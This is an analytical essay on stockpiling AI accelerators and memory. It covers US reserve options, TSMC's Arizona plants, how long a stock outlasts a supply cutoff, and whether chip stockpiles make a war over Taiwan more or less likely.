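The United States has plenty of experience storing materials. CFR's *The Stockpile Gap* reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a $12 billion programme meant to protect American businesses from shortages. It stores critical minerals, which stay useful for decades in storage. Oil also keeps well, and a refinery can use a barrel from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve much as it uses any other. But an accelerator loses nearly a third of its value in a year, so the government would have to keep replacing its stock. At the average prices of late 2026, $12 billion would buy about 800,000 H100-equivalents with their servers, or 2% of American capacity.

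Newkirk's version of a petroleum-style reserve avoids part of this problem by starting with simple chips whose designs change slowly. Buyers would first agree on standard versions, so that one type of stored microcontroller could be used in many products. High-capacity memory and some programmable processors would be added later. This reserve would help car plants and other factories that a reserve of accelerators would not. But Newkirk admits that these industries may have too few chips in common for a single standard to work.

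Carroll proposes that the military borrow accelerators only when it needs them. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines promise aircraft to the Pentagon for emergencies in return for access to its peacetime business. The Pentagon has called on the fleet three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. Carroll wants similar contracts with commercial data centres and argues against filling classified data centres with spare chips, because the chips would sit idle between crises and raise prices for everyone else.

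Such contracts could cost far less than storage. If the government paid data centres a standby fee of 2% of the October rent, reserving 10,000 H100s would cost about $5 million a year. Storing that many chips unused would cost the country $205 million in lost computing.

The difficult part is security. Commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical protection, and current rules bar classified work from them. Carroll would rely on software to separate military data from other customers' data and to erase it afterwards. Google Cloud already does this for sensitive unclassified information, but Carroll accepts that these controls are not foolproof and asks the government to fund more research. Until that research succeeds, a modest number of chips in classified data centres is still the safer way to cover the first weeks of a war, and the military can also use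 them in peacetime.

The compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues discussed in 2024 has a different purpose, which is to give society time to adapt to AI. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading accelerators at market prices, then control how quickly they were sold or leased. This reserve would deliberately keep chips from AI developers, which is the main drawback of an ordinary reserve.

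In one of their examples, the reserve fills only half of the orders from the previous six months and keeps the rest for at least six more. With world capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips it held back would make up

½ × (1 − 2.5^(−½)) ≈ 18%

of the world total. That would be a large stock to have in a cutoff. The operator could also recover some of its costs by renting the chips out for harmless work such as graphics rendering, so they would not all be idle. But Sastry and colleagues warn that such a reserve would need a great deal of money up front and might give its managers too much power. A government that only wanted insurance against a blockade would have no reason to accept either.

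**Dies and memory** cost far less than finished accelerators. By Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory for a million H100-equivalents cost about $3 billion to make, while the finished chips sold for about $15 billion. Much of the difference is profit for the chip designers, who would want a share of it before letting anyone store their dies. Memory is also so scarce that storing it in 2026 would have kept new accelerators from being finished. Stored memory might also not work with newer chips, since Huawei's old memory worked only with an old chip design.

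### What Arizona makes, and where the chips go next

New factories cost much more to build than a reserve of any likely size, but they earn money in ordinary years and keep producing during a cutoff. TSMC has pledged $265 billion to its American projects. President Trump said $365 billion at the December ceremony, but the company confirmed the lower figure to AP and said it had no timeline for reaching it.

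| Arizona project | State in late 2026 | Expected production |
|---|---|---|
| First TSMC plant (4 nm) | In volume production since late 2024 | Already running |
| Second TSMC plant (3 nm) | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third TSMC plant (2 nm family) | Under construction, machines due in September 2027 | No firm date |
| Fourth TSMC plant (2 nm family) | Early construction | No firm date |
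| Fifth phase | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No firm date |
| Amkor packaging plant | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | Under construction | By 2029 |

The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) give the dates for the second plant. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the equipment date for the third. The full Arizona plan has ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan, so the island will remain the centre of its production.

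The first plant already makes AI chips. In July 2026 it produced some of the first American-made dies for Nvidia's GB300, as Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. It also makes chips for AMD and Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. In a cutoff, the government could tell the plant to make accelerators first. If the plant used all 30,000 of its monthly wafers for Blackwell, and 60% of the dies worked, it could make enough dies for 540,000 B200s a month.

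Those chips would still need advanced packaging, which TSMC does only in Asia. Amkor, an American packaging company, will be the first to offer a large alternative in Arizona, with Apple and Nvidia as its lead customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amkor breaks ground on Arizona advanced packaging campus*. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the company intends to offer CoWoS, its own packaging technology, there by 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico and Oregon, as La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar* notes. But Intel uses its own technology, so Nvidia would probably have to adapt any design made for CoWoS.

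The United States is therefore most exposed before early 2028, because until then it has processor dies but little capacity to turn them into accelerators. The first phase of Amkor's plant costs about $2 billion. The government could spend the same amount to keep about 160,000 extra H200s in storage for one year.

Making dies in America adds surprisingly little to the price of an accelerator. Industry executives told Mickle that American chips cost over 25% more, because of higher labour, material and permitting costs. But processor dies made up only 13% to 14% of the $52 billion that the industry spent on accelerator components in 2025. Making every one of those dies in the United States would have added

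$52 billion × 13.5% × 25% ≈ $1.8 billion

to the cost of chips that sold for roughly a hundred times as much. The estimate leaves out subsidies and any extra cost of American packaging. TSMC's own figures also suggest a manageable cost. It expects its overseas plants to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, or $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion on the $40.2 billion it earned in the second quarter of 2026.

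Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants American plants to meet 40%, and later 50%, of US demand for leading chips. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that projects under way should increase US capacity to make chips of all kinds by half by 2030, but that the country would still have only about 10% of world output because others are expanding too. More production at home could also change how much the United States has at stake in Taiwan.

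Once Arizona can package its own dies, its plants will still lack memory. The 540,000 B200s a month would take 4.3 million stacks of HBM a month, a third of the stockpile China had built before the 2024 controls. The plants could use South Korean HBM as long as it kept arriving, but if a war interrupted that supply as well, stored HBM would be worth more than stored accelerators of the same price. At 2025 costs, $15 billion would have bought a million finished H100-equivalents, or the memory for about six million. The government would have to replace the stacks as designs changed, and it would do best to buy them after the current shortage, when fewer unfinished accelerators would need the same memory.

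## Does a threat to withhold chips work against a state that has stockpiled?

A stockpile of memory or accelerators would help its owner through a blockade, and it would help just as much if a supplier stopped selling as a punishment. Some researchers want to enforce international rules on AI by refusing chips to countries that break them. A country that had bought enough chips in advance might break the rules anyway.

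### Why Belfield thinks chips are hard to stockpile

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with international safeguards. A new agency would check whether each country regulated the most advanced AI to a common standard. Countries that failed could not import large quantities of the best chips until they complied.

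A threat to withhold chips works only if buyers need a steady supply. Belfield argues that they do, because new generations of chips appear so quickly that old ones are out of date within years or even months. A company that wants to keep up with the best AI developers has to keep buying, so a supplier can make it fall behind by refusing its next order. There are also few suppliers to coordinate, since many steps in making an AI chip involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

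This argument is stronger for chips than for enriched uranium. A country that stockpiled uranium before a ban could wait decades to use it, because it stays usable that long and a rival's newer uranium doesn't make it less useful.

Belfield assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through larger training runs. Belfield accepts that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if better algorithms made up for a lack of chips or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

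### Why a draft treaty still limits stockpiles

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reason similarly about chip sales in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but would need unanimous approval from the treaty's executive council to buy chipmaking equipment. Countries outside the treaty could normally buy neither.

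The paper explains the difference by how long each purchase lasts. AI chips typically last only a few years, so selling them affects what a country can do for a fairly short time, whereas a factory can produce chips for many years. A country that could buy factories might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Customers still rent six-year-old A100s, which suggests that "a few years" is too short. But even a short-lived stock could be dangerous if its owner needed it for only a few months. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speed the paper assumes, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit and 10,000 would take about 28 hours, so refusing to sell more chips would not stop a run on the larger stock.

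Scher and colleagues therefore let the council cap the world's yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling, and they rely mainly on inspections. Members would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared, monitored site.

Their treaty would also make a stockpile last longer. It restricts research on better AI chips and how to manufacture them, and the production cap would allow only replacements and modest growth. A hidden stockpile would then become less useful mainly because chips break down, and at a 9% yearly failure rate it would take more than seven years to lose half of them. Belfield's threat depends on other countries advancing quickly, so it would be weakest under a treaty that had stopped them from doing so.

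### How long a stock lasts against a growing leader

Suppose a state has a fraction *s* of the leader's computing capacity when its supply stops, and needs at least a fraction *m* to achieve its aim. If the leader's capacity grows by a factor *G* each year, dilution reduces the state's fraction to *s* ÷ *G*^*t* after *t* years. The stock becomes too small at the time *T* when

*s* ÷ *G*^*T* = *m*

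Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*T* = ln(*s*/*m*) ÷ ln *G*

World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the leader grows at that rate, a state that starts with half its capacity and needs a tenth can hold out for

ln 5 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.61 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.35 years

or about 16 months. Doubling the stock adds ln 2 ÷ ln *G*, which is only about 7 months, however large the stock was before. To hold out a full year longer, the state would need 3.3 times as many chips, and for two more years it would need 11 times as many.

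All of this assumes that the leader keeps growing at the same rate after the cutoff. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. But the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year on an Epoch AI index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, though total chip production will limit them more as their share increases. A state trying to keep up with either company should therefore use a higher *G* than the world average.

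| Yearly growth of the leader | Time to fall from half of the leader's capacity to a tenth | Extra time from doubling the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents, latest year) | 13 months | 5 months |
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 16 months | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold (recent rate) | 21 months | 9 months |
| 1.5-fold (a severe slowdown) | 4 years | 21 months |

Chip failures of 9% a year would shorten the first three results by one or two months. In a general cutoff the leader would stop growing too, and the formula would give no limit.

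### What the state needs its chips for

*m* is the least certain number in the formula. Belfield's argument is mostly about companies, which lose customers when a competitor offers a better model. A government may only want to keep translating documents or analysing satellite images as well as it does today, in which case the leader's growth makes no difference to it.

A fixed task also takes less computing over time. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better hardware explains little of that, because a dollar buys only about 30% more computing each year. Even at the slowest rate, the same chips might do about seven times as much of the same work after a year, or somewhat less if part of the fall came from lower profit margins. A state that needs its chips only for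 such a task could ignore a cutoff until they broke down.

Some government tasks that seem fixed get harder over time. A system that defends a power grid against hackers has to keep up with the AI that the hackers use, so a model that was good enough in 2026 could be useless by 2028. A threat to withhold chips would therefore work better against a state that worried about such attacks.

**Copied models** weaken the threat even when the state wants AI close to the best. It could download an open-weight model or train its own on a better model's answers, and would then need chips mainly to run the model. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits on three eight-chip H100 servers, so 10,000 H100s could run more than 400 copies. Chinese developers were perhaps three to six months behind the Americans in September 2026, and a state that used their models would be about as far behind without doing a large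 training run. This works only while developers keep publishing good models or fail to stop others from copying them.

**Domestic chips** would help most with a fixed task. If a state's own factories increase its capacity by a factor *H* each year, the formula becomes

*T* = ln(*s*/*m*) ÷ (ln *G* − ln *H*)

The state keeps its relative position only if *H* is at least as large as *G*. China is far from that. Huawei's 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents, would add about 17% in a year to China's projected stock of 5.2 million. Suppose China lost every foreign source at the end of 2026, Huawei repeated its 2026 output in the first year and doubled it each year after that, and American capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. After three years, China's capacity would have more than doubled, but it would have fallen from 14% of American capacity to about 2%. Without any domestic chips, it would have fallen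 to 0.9%.

**Rented and smuggled chips** can make a cutoff less complete than it looks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check how buyers use chips, catch shipments diverted through other countries, and stop banned customers from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips, but don't themselves provide any of these abilities. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 bans unlicensed rentals to large Chinese users, but officials still have to find out who is renting.

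Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, citing smuggling and better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built competitive models cheaply despite the controls. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s when they were still fairly new, so its success doesn't show that the same chips would be enough three years later.

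### Can the supplier outlast the stock?

A cutoff would affect a state with no reserve gradually. If the state had planned to increase its computing capacity 2.5-fold a year, it would be 7% below plan after one month, 37% after six months and 60% after a year. If it had unused chips in storage equal to half of those in use, and the buildings and power to run them, it could keep growing as planned for another five months.

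The supplier therefore has to keep the ban in place long after announcing it. Suppose the supplier has a 50% chance of giving up each year and the leader grows 2.5-fold a year. A state that can hold out for 21 months then has a 70% chance of outlasting the ban, and doubling its stock raises that to 82%. If the supplier had only a 10% chance of giving up each year, the state's chances would be 17% and 23%. A larger stock is most useful to a state that expects its supplier to give up.

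American policy offers evidence for both views. Chatham House calls Washington's recent record "inconsistent and mercurial". President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip exports to most of the world, but President Trump scrapped it in May 2025. The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China lasted three months. Trump then allowed sales of the H200 with a 25% tariff. Meanwhile, Congress worked on the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be.

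The ban on Nvidia's best chips has lasted much longer. It began in October 2022 and has remained in place through a change of president. China had to wait more than three years for permission to buy the H200, and by then the chip was a generation old. Most reversals have covered weaker or older chips, which would do less to keep a buyer at the frontier. A state planning to compete at the frontier would be unwise to count on a quick reversal, but a state that needed only adequate chips would have better reason to wait for one.

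A ban also costs the supplier less when chips are scarce, because other customers will take the factory capacity, as Nvidia's switch from H200s to Rubin showed. In a glut, the withheld chips would go unsold, and chip companies would press the government harder to lift the ban. The falling rental prices of Blackwell chips in November 2026 suggest that a glut could become a problem.

Other governments also have to hold firm. Belfield's agreement needs Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which joined the existing controls partly because they share American concerns about China. Chatham House argues that Washington's policy changes make it hard for these partners to plan. If one of them expected the United States to give in, it would have less reason to turn away customers in the meantime.

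### A Gulf importer

The United Arab Emirates depends more on American chips than China does. Its two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, may buy advanced chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). After that, they must either have become American companies or apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security for a decision. The rule doesn't say what becoming an American company involves. Saudi Arabia's access is less secure because Washington can revoke its licence for a particular product or user.

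The UAE could stockpile in the months before the deadline, but it has little time left. An order placed in early December would arrive in late March at the earliest, so the UAE would probably have to buy existing chips or take over another buyer's place in the queue.

Money would be less of a problem. EnterpriseAM reports that the Middle East has about 2.2 gigawatts of data centres under construction. If they were all for AI, they could hold about a million B300s, or 2.6 million H100-equivalents. At the average price in late 2026, that much computing power would cost nearly $30 billion, not counting servers. The purchase would also be about a quarter of what the world produces in three months, far too large to hide from Nvidia or Washington.

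Such a stock would fill the buildings now under construction, but the region has another 12 gigawatts in planning. Gulf funds have mostly invested alongside the American technology companies rather than trying to compete with them directly. The UAE wants to host a growing share of those companies' computing, and it can't do that with a fixed number of chips. Much of the software also comes from American companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, so Washington could restrict that too.

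War makes a stock of chips in the Gulf less reliable. Two Amazon facilities in the UAE were hit in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the affected zones. By the same formula, a state that lost 30% of its chips in an attack would lose nearly five months of holding time at 2.5-fold growth. A large cloud company can move its customers' work to another country, but a government running its own data centre may have nowhere else to run its work.

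Access to chips has already influenced Emirati policy. G42 cut its ties to Huawei, and the UAE works with an American export control officer to stop smuggling. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. These changes support Belfield's view that chips are a useful incentive. But Washington didn't grant the latest access in return for AI regulation. The Commerce Department cited Emirati support in the war against Iran and the UAE's importance as a trading partner, Semafor reported in *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

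The United States would also lose by cutting off the Gulf. One purpose of its partnerships there is to have the region build on American technology instead of Chinese alternatives, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and an Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democrats have questioned whether that purchase affected the chip approvals, while the White House denies any conflict of interest. So the UAE may reasonably doubt that Washington would maintain a ban for 16 months over a breach of AI rules.

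### China

China has far more chips than the UAE, but by this measure its stock would last only a short time. China will have about 14% of American capacity at the end of 2026. If it needed a tenth of American capacity to compete and lost all new supply, it would fall below that level in four to five months, with American capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. If it needed only a twentieth, it would have about 13 months.

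Chinese developers' recent success can't settle which figure is closer, because they have never had to rely on a fixed stock alone.

Washington also has less left to threaten, because China already can't buy the best chips. Belfield's agreement would let Beijing regain access by accepting inspections, so for China it would work more as an offer than as a punishment. Beijing has shown only limited interest in such offers. It restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them, and according to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's leading source of new AI computing power.

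The UAE would be easier to pressure with chips than China, because it has no domestic chip supplier like Huawei and its plans depend on American partners. China has more to gain from renewed access, but it has spent years preparing to do without it. Some critics add that cutting China off removes a mutual dependence that helps prevent war, which would be a drawback even if the threat worked.

### Making a cutoff take effect sooner

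Suppliers could make a cutoff take effect immediately by renting out computing power instead of selling chips, because renters have no chips to stockpile. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends giving small buyers cloud access and limiting their direct purchases, mainly so that governments can keep track of the hardware. But a state that feared a cutoff would insist on owning its chips.

Belfield suggests building the supplier's control into the chip. A small extra processor would need a regularly renewed, digitally signed permit from the supplier, and without one the accelerator would slow down or stop. The supplier could then switch off chips already in the stockpile as well as refuse new orders. Buyers would have good reason to avoid these chips or try to disable the mechanism, and any chip sold before the mechanism was introduced would keep working.

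Governments would also have to know where the chips were. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new chip from the factory, refusing transfers outside the agreement, and halting production at any plant that inspectors can't track. According to the paper, factory controls would weaken if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, because smaller and less advanced plants could then make enough chips. Lower computing needs would also make older stocks more useful.

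Scher and colleagues estimate that secure on-chip controls were probably two to five years away in late 2025. Fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were. By then, a state that wants to compete at the frontier would probably have outgrown its present stock. The threat is less effective against a state that only wants to keep running today's models, because it could go on using older chips that no supplier can switch off.

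## Do chip stockpiles make a war over Taiwan less likely?

A stockpile reduces the harm a state suffers from losing its chip supply, whether the cause is a sales ban or its own attack on Taiwan. A Chinese stockpile could therefore make an attack more likely. An American stockpile could make war more or less likely, because a blockade would do less damage to the United States, but Washington would also have less reason to defend the island. Nobody has measured these effects, and most writing on the subject is about factories and export controls, so its arguments apply only partly to stockpiles.

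### Four effects in one inequality

Suppose the Chinese government compares an attack, which could be an invasion or a blockade, with continued peace. It has reason to attack if

*p* × *G* − *C* > *V*

where *p* is the chance that the attack achieves its aim, *G* is what Beijing would gain from success, *C* is the expected cost of attacking, and *V* is the value of staying at peace. *V* includes the chance of getting Taiwan later, either peacefully or by attacking at a better time.

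| Stock | What it changes | Term | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese stock | China loses less computing when its supply stops | *C* falls | Rises |
| An American stock, as protection from a blockade | Washington can wait longer before it presses for a settlement | *p* falls | Falls |
| An American stock, as a substitute for Taiwan | Washington has less reason to fight | *p* rises and *C* falls | Rises |
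| A Chinese stock that is shrinking or ageing | China's position gets worse while it waits | *V* falls | Rises, and sooner |

A stock of accelerators would probably lower *C* only slightly. China would need 5.2 million H100-equivalents to double its projected capacity at the end of 2026, which would cost about $57 billion at late-2026 prices. That is 2% of the $2.8 trillion that McKinsey expected China to lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. Even if each chip became worth five times its price in a cutoff, the stock would offset only a tenth of the loss.

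The two American effects can cancel out. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success if the United States fights and an 80% chance if it stays out. If it is equally likely to do either, the overall chance of success, *p*, is 55%. A stockpile that lowered the chance of American intervention from 50% to 40% would raise *p* to 60%. To leave China's incentive to attack unchanged, the same stockpile would have to lower *p* by more than five percentage points in some other way, because China would also expect to lose less in a war.

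A stockpile of AI chips would probably do little to deter a war over Taiwan. Taiwan makes its own chips but imports nearly all its fuel, and China has practised exploiting this. Its exercises since 2022 have included boarding ships and attacking simulated gas terminals, according to an early 2026 analysis in the Taiwan-focused publication Domino Theory. An American chip stockpile would not help Taiwan through a fuel shortage. It would matter only if American impatience over lost chip supplies would otherwise force a settlement, and existing American data centres could keep running through a long blockade without it.

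### Who believes in the silicon shield?

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan because the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China stop the island's exports of computer hardware. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, compares the idea to the belief that Washington would step in to protect Kuwait's oil. By 2021 China depended on Taiwanese chips too, so people began to argue that it would also hold back from attacking to avoid losing its own supply. An American stockpile weakens Addison's argument, and a Chinese stockpile weakens the later one.

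Some of Taiwan's leaders no longer rely on the "silicon shield", the idea that the island's chip industry helps protect it from attack. President Lai Ching-te argued in February 2026 that American support predates the chip industry's importance and rests on commitments such as the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. His deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, has said he is "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and puts geography, values and democracy first. The public seems less willing to discount the shield. Domino Theory cites polls in which most Taiwanese thought that moving production abroad weakens it, and over 80% attributed TSMC's American investments to pressure from Washington.

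Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, doubts that the shield has ever deterred Beijing. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, he describes an attack on Taiwan as an act of optimism by Xi Jinping, who would have to believe that war would achieve more than peaceful methods and that the harm to China would be manageable. Those beliefs correspond to the terms of the inequality. Pottinger thinks chips are unlikely to decide whether Xi attacks, but he still wants Chinese planners to expect severe shortages.

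### The network behind TSMC

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's dependence on other countries protects Taiwan. Its best production lines need American design software, Japanese chemicals and Dutch lithography machines, which in turn need German lasers and mirrors. If one supplier stops, production stops too. A factory that could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone would give China a good reason to invade, because an army could capture it and restart production. Pham and Scholten call this dependence a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

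This argument rests on a wider claim that the kind of goods countries trade matters more for peace than the amount. Russia's large trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine, and Russia later found other buyers for its energy with manageable disruption. An army could also seize much of what Russia wanted in Ukraine, such as farmland and gas, but it could not seize a chip supply chain spread over many countries.

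The argument is an example of deterrence by denial, which discourages an invasion by making what China would capture worthless. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable their most advanced machines remotely in a Chinese invasion. McKinney had gone further in 2021, when he and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chipmaking machines if China invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected that destroying them would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that the threat deters only if Beijing is certain it would never get working factories.

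McKinney is less confident than Pham and Scholten that missing foreign parts would keep China from running captured plants. Chinese engineers made older lithography machines do more than many experts expected, and given time they might get the plants working well enough. A remote shutdown also needs a connection, and China could cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables that link Taiwan to the internet before an invasion.

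This suggests that some stockpiles should worry Taiwan more than others. A Chinese store of spare parts, chemicals and design software for TSMC's type of production line could help an occupier restart one sooner, which would raise *G*, while a store of finished accelerators would not.

### What does China still have to lose?

Pham, Scholten and McKinney all believe that American export controls weaken the deterrent. A simple calculation shows why, and when a stockpile matters.

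Let *L* be what China would lose if its chip supply stopped, and let *e* be the chance that it would keep that supply if it stayed at peace. War would bring the loss for certain. Peace would bring it with a probability of 1 − *e*, because Washington might ban the sales anyway. The extra loss from choosing war is therefore

*L* − (1 − *e*) × *L* = *e* × *L*

If *L* is 100 and China is 90% sure of its peacetime supply, the prospect of losing chips adds 90 to its expected loss from a war. If China is only 20% sure, it adds 20. McKinney likewise argues that the more Washington withholds in peacetime, the smaller the shock when it withholds everything in a war.

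A stockpile that halves *L* reduces deterrence by 45 points in the first case and only 10 in the second. It makes war less damaging to the country that holds it, but it also makes a peacetime ban easier to bear, and for a country that expects a ban these effects nearly cancel. China has been unable to buy Nvidia's best accelerators legally since 2022, so a stock of them would change its reasons for war much less than a stock of the ordinary chips and memory it can still buy freely.

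The same product, *e* × *L*, explains why people who want China to stay dependent recommend opposite policies. Pham and Scholten want narrower controls, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them, so that China can expect to keep its supply and has less reason to replace it. They argue that the broad controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency, and that Washington has wasted the time the controls were meant to provide by changing them so often. Pottinger wants stricter controls on machines and their components, including the power supplies and vacuum systems that Chinese toolmakers import, but would let China keep buying most finished chips. This would keep *L* high by preventing China from making its own chips.

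China's leaders announced their goal of chip self-sufficiency long before the export controls. According to Pottinger, a 2014 government plan aimed for China to lead the world's semiconductor industry by 2030. Controls may have sped up the effort, but removing them would probably not end it. Pham and Scholten admit that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an attack soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead and accept weaker deterrence later.

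### Could the controls themselves provoke an attack?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that Taiwan's chip factories could give China a reason to attack. American AI companies depend on those factories, while export controls keep Chinese companies from using them for their best chips. An attack would stop the American supply, and China would lose little that it was still allowed to buy. If Beijing thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage in AI, it could attack both to take Taiwan and to slow its rival. In the inequality, the second aim raises *G*, and *V* falls because peace would mean China falling further behind.

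They also think China's opportunity to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan will shrink once plants in Arizona can make and package enough chips, which they did not expect before 2030. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a system might let the United States defeat a nuclear power without suffering retaliation, China or Russia could see the project as a threat to its existence and attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. Either might do so without wanting an all-out war, gambling that a limited strike would not escalate.

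Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration. They note that China's AI policy concentrates on uses in industry, which suggests that Chinese leaders may not expect a decisive breakthrough. Their warning depends on those leaders changing their minds, which outsiders could easily miss.

However, an attack would still leave the United States with about seven times China's computing capacity. The war would only stop that lead from growing. That might appeal to a government that believed the next two years of growth would decide the contest, but it would appeal to few others.

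An American stockpile would make Taiwan a less useful target for the same reason that Arizona's factories would. But if the stockpile took years to build, China would have a reason to strike before it was full.

### Aims older than the chip industry

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Sherry Hsiao thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted unification long before anyone made advanced chips in Taiwan, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. Hsiao also points to the Chinese proposal to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, which Beijing would be unlikely to consider if it planned to capture TSMC for its factories.

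McKinney replies that this kind of argument explains why China wants Taiwan but not why it hasn't attacked. For 75 years the drawbacks of attacking have outweighed the benefits, and losing chips is now one of those drawbacks. If *G* is mostly political and very large, chips will rarely decide whether China attacks, but they could when the two sides of the inequality are close.

McKinney also offers some evidence that influential people in China think about TSMC this way. In June 2022 the economist Chen Wenling called on China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. One economist's speech is weak evidence of what Xi intends, and McKinney concedes that such examples are not conclusive.

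Hsiao takes the foundry proposal as a sign that Beijing is not after the factories. That may be true, but by Pham and Scholten's reasoning the proposal may also lower *L*, so that China would lose less by destroying the factories.

The think tank Defense Priorities, which favours military restraint, had reached a similar view of Beijing's aims by about September 2022 but drew a different lesson. It thinks Taiwan's factories would be of little use to China, which could not run them, and would do little to deter it. If the loss of chips is enough to stop China, it will wait until it can make its own, and if it is willing to fight the United States over Taiwan, it won't worry about chips. Its paper cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would cut China's economic output by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%. Fighting such a war to protect the chip supply would cost the United States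 more than losing it, and would probably interrupt the supply anyway. Building up forces near Taiwan could also convince Beijing that it has to act soon.

The choice between waiting and ignoring chips leaves out a state that is unsure what else it would lose in a war. A government that thinks the United States may stay out expects smaller losses overall, so the loss of chips makes up a larger share of them. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that an American reserve would do much to deter an attack, since a China willing to risk losing a third of its output would not be deterred by spare accelerators in American data centres.

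### Would Washington care less about Taiwan?

A 2026 policy brief from the Brookings Institution is the clearest evidence that stockpiling chips and abandoning Taiwan can be part of the same policy. It proposes that the United States openly declare it will not fight for Taiwan. To prepare, Washington would move forces away from China's coast, build more chip factories at home and store older chips as a "good enough" substitute during shortages. The plan relies partly on China's current dependence on TSMC to delay an attack during these preparations.

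The brief's main argument for staying out, however, is that a war over Taiwan could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side and might turn nuclear, and that the island is not vital to American security. Someone who accepts that would want to stay out with or without a stockpile. But a stockpile would remove one objection to staying out, which might make the choice easier for an undecided president.

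Pham and Scholten fear the same result from American factories, and Domino Theory describes the danger as disruption becoming "tolerable". American officials argue that more joint production would give the United States more to protect. Dependence on Taiwan has so far been growing. Hsiao reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems use 150 suppliers in Taiwan. OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip, and six Taiwanese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI server production.

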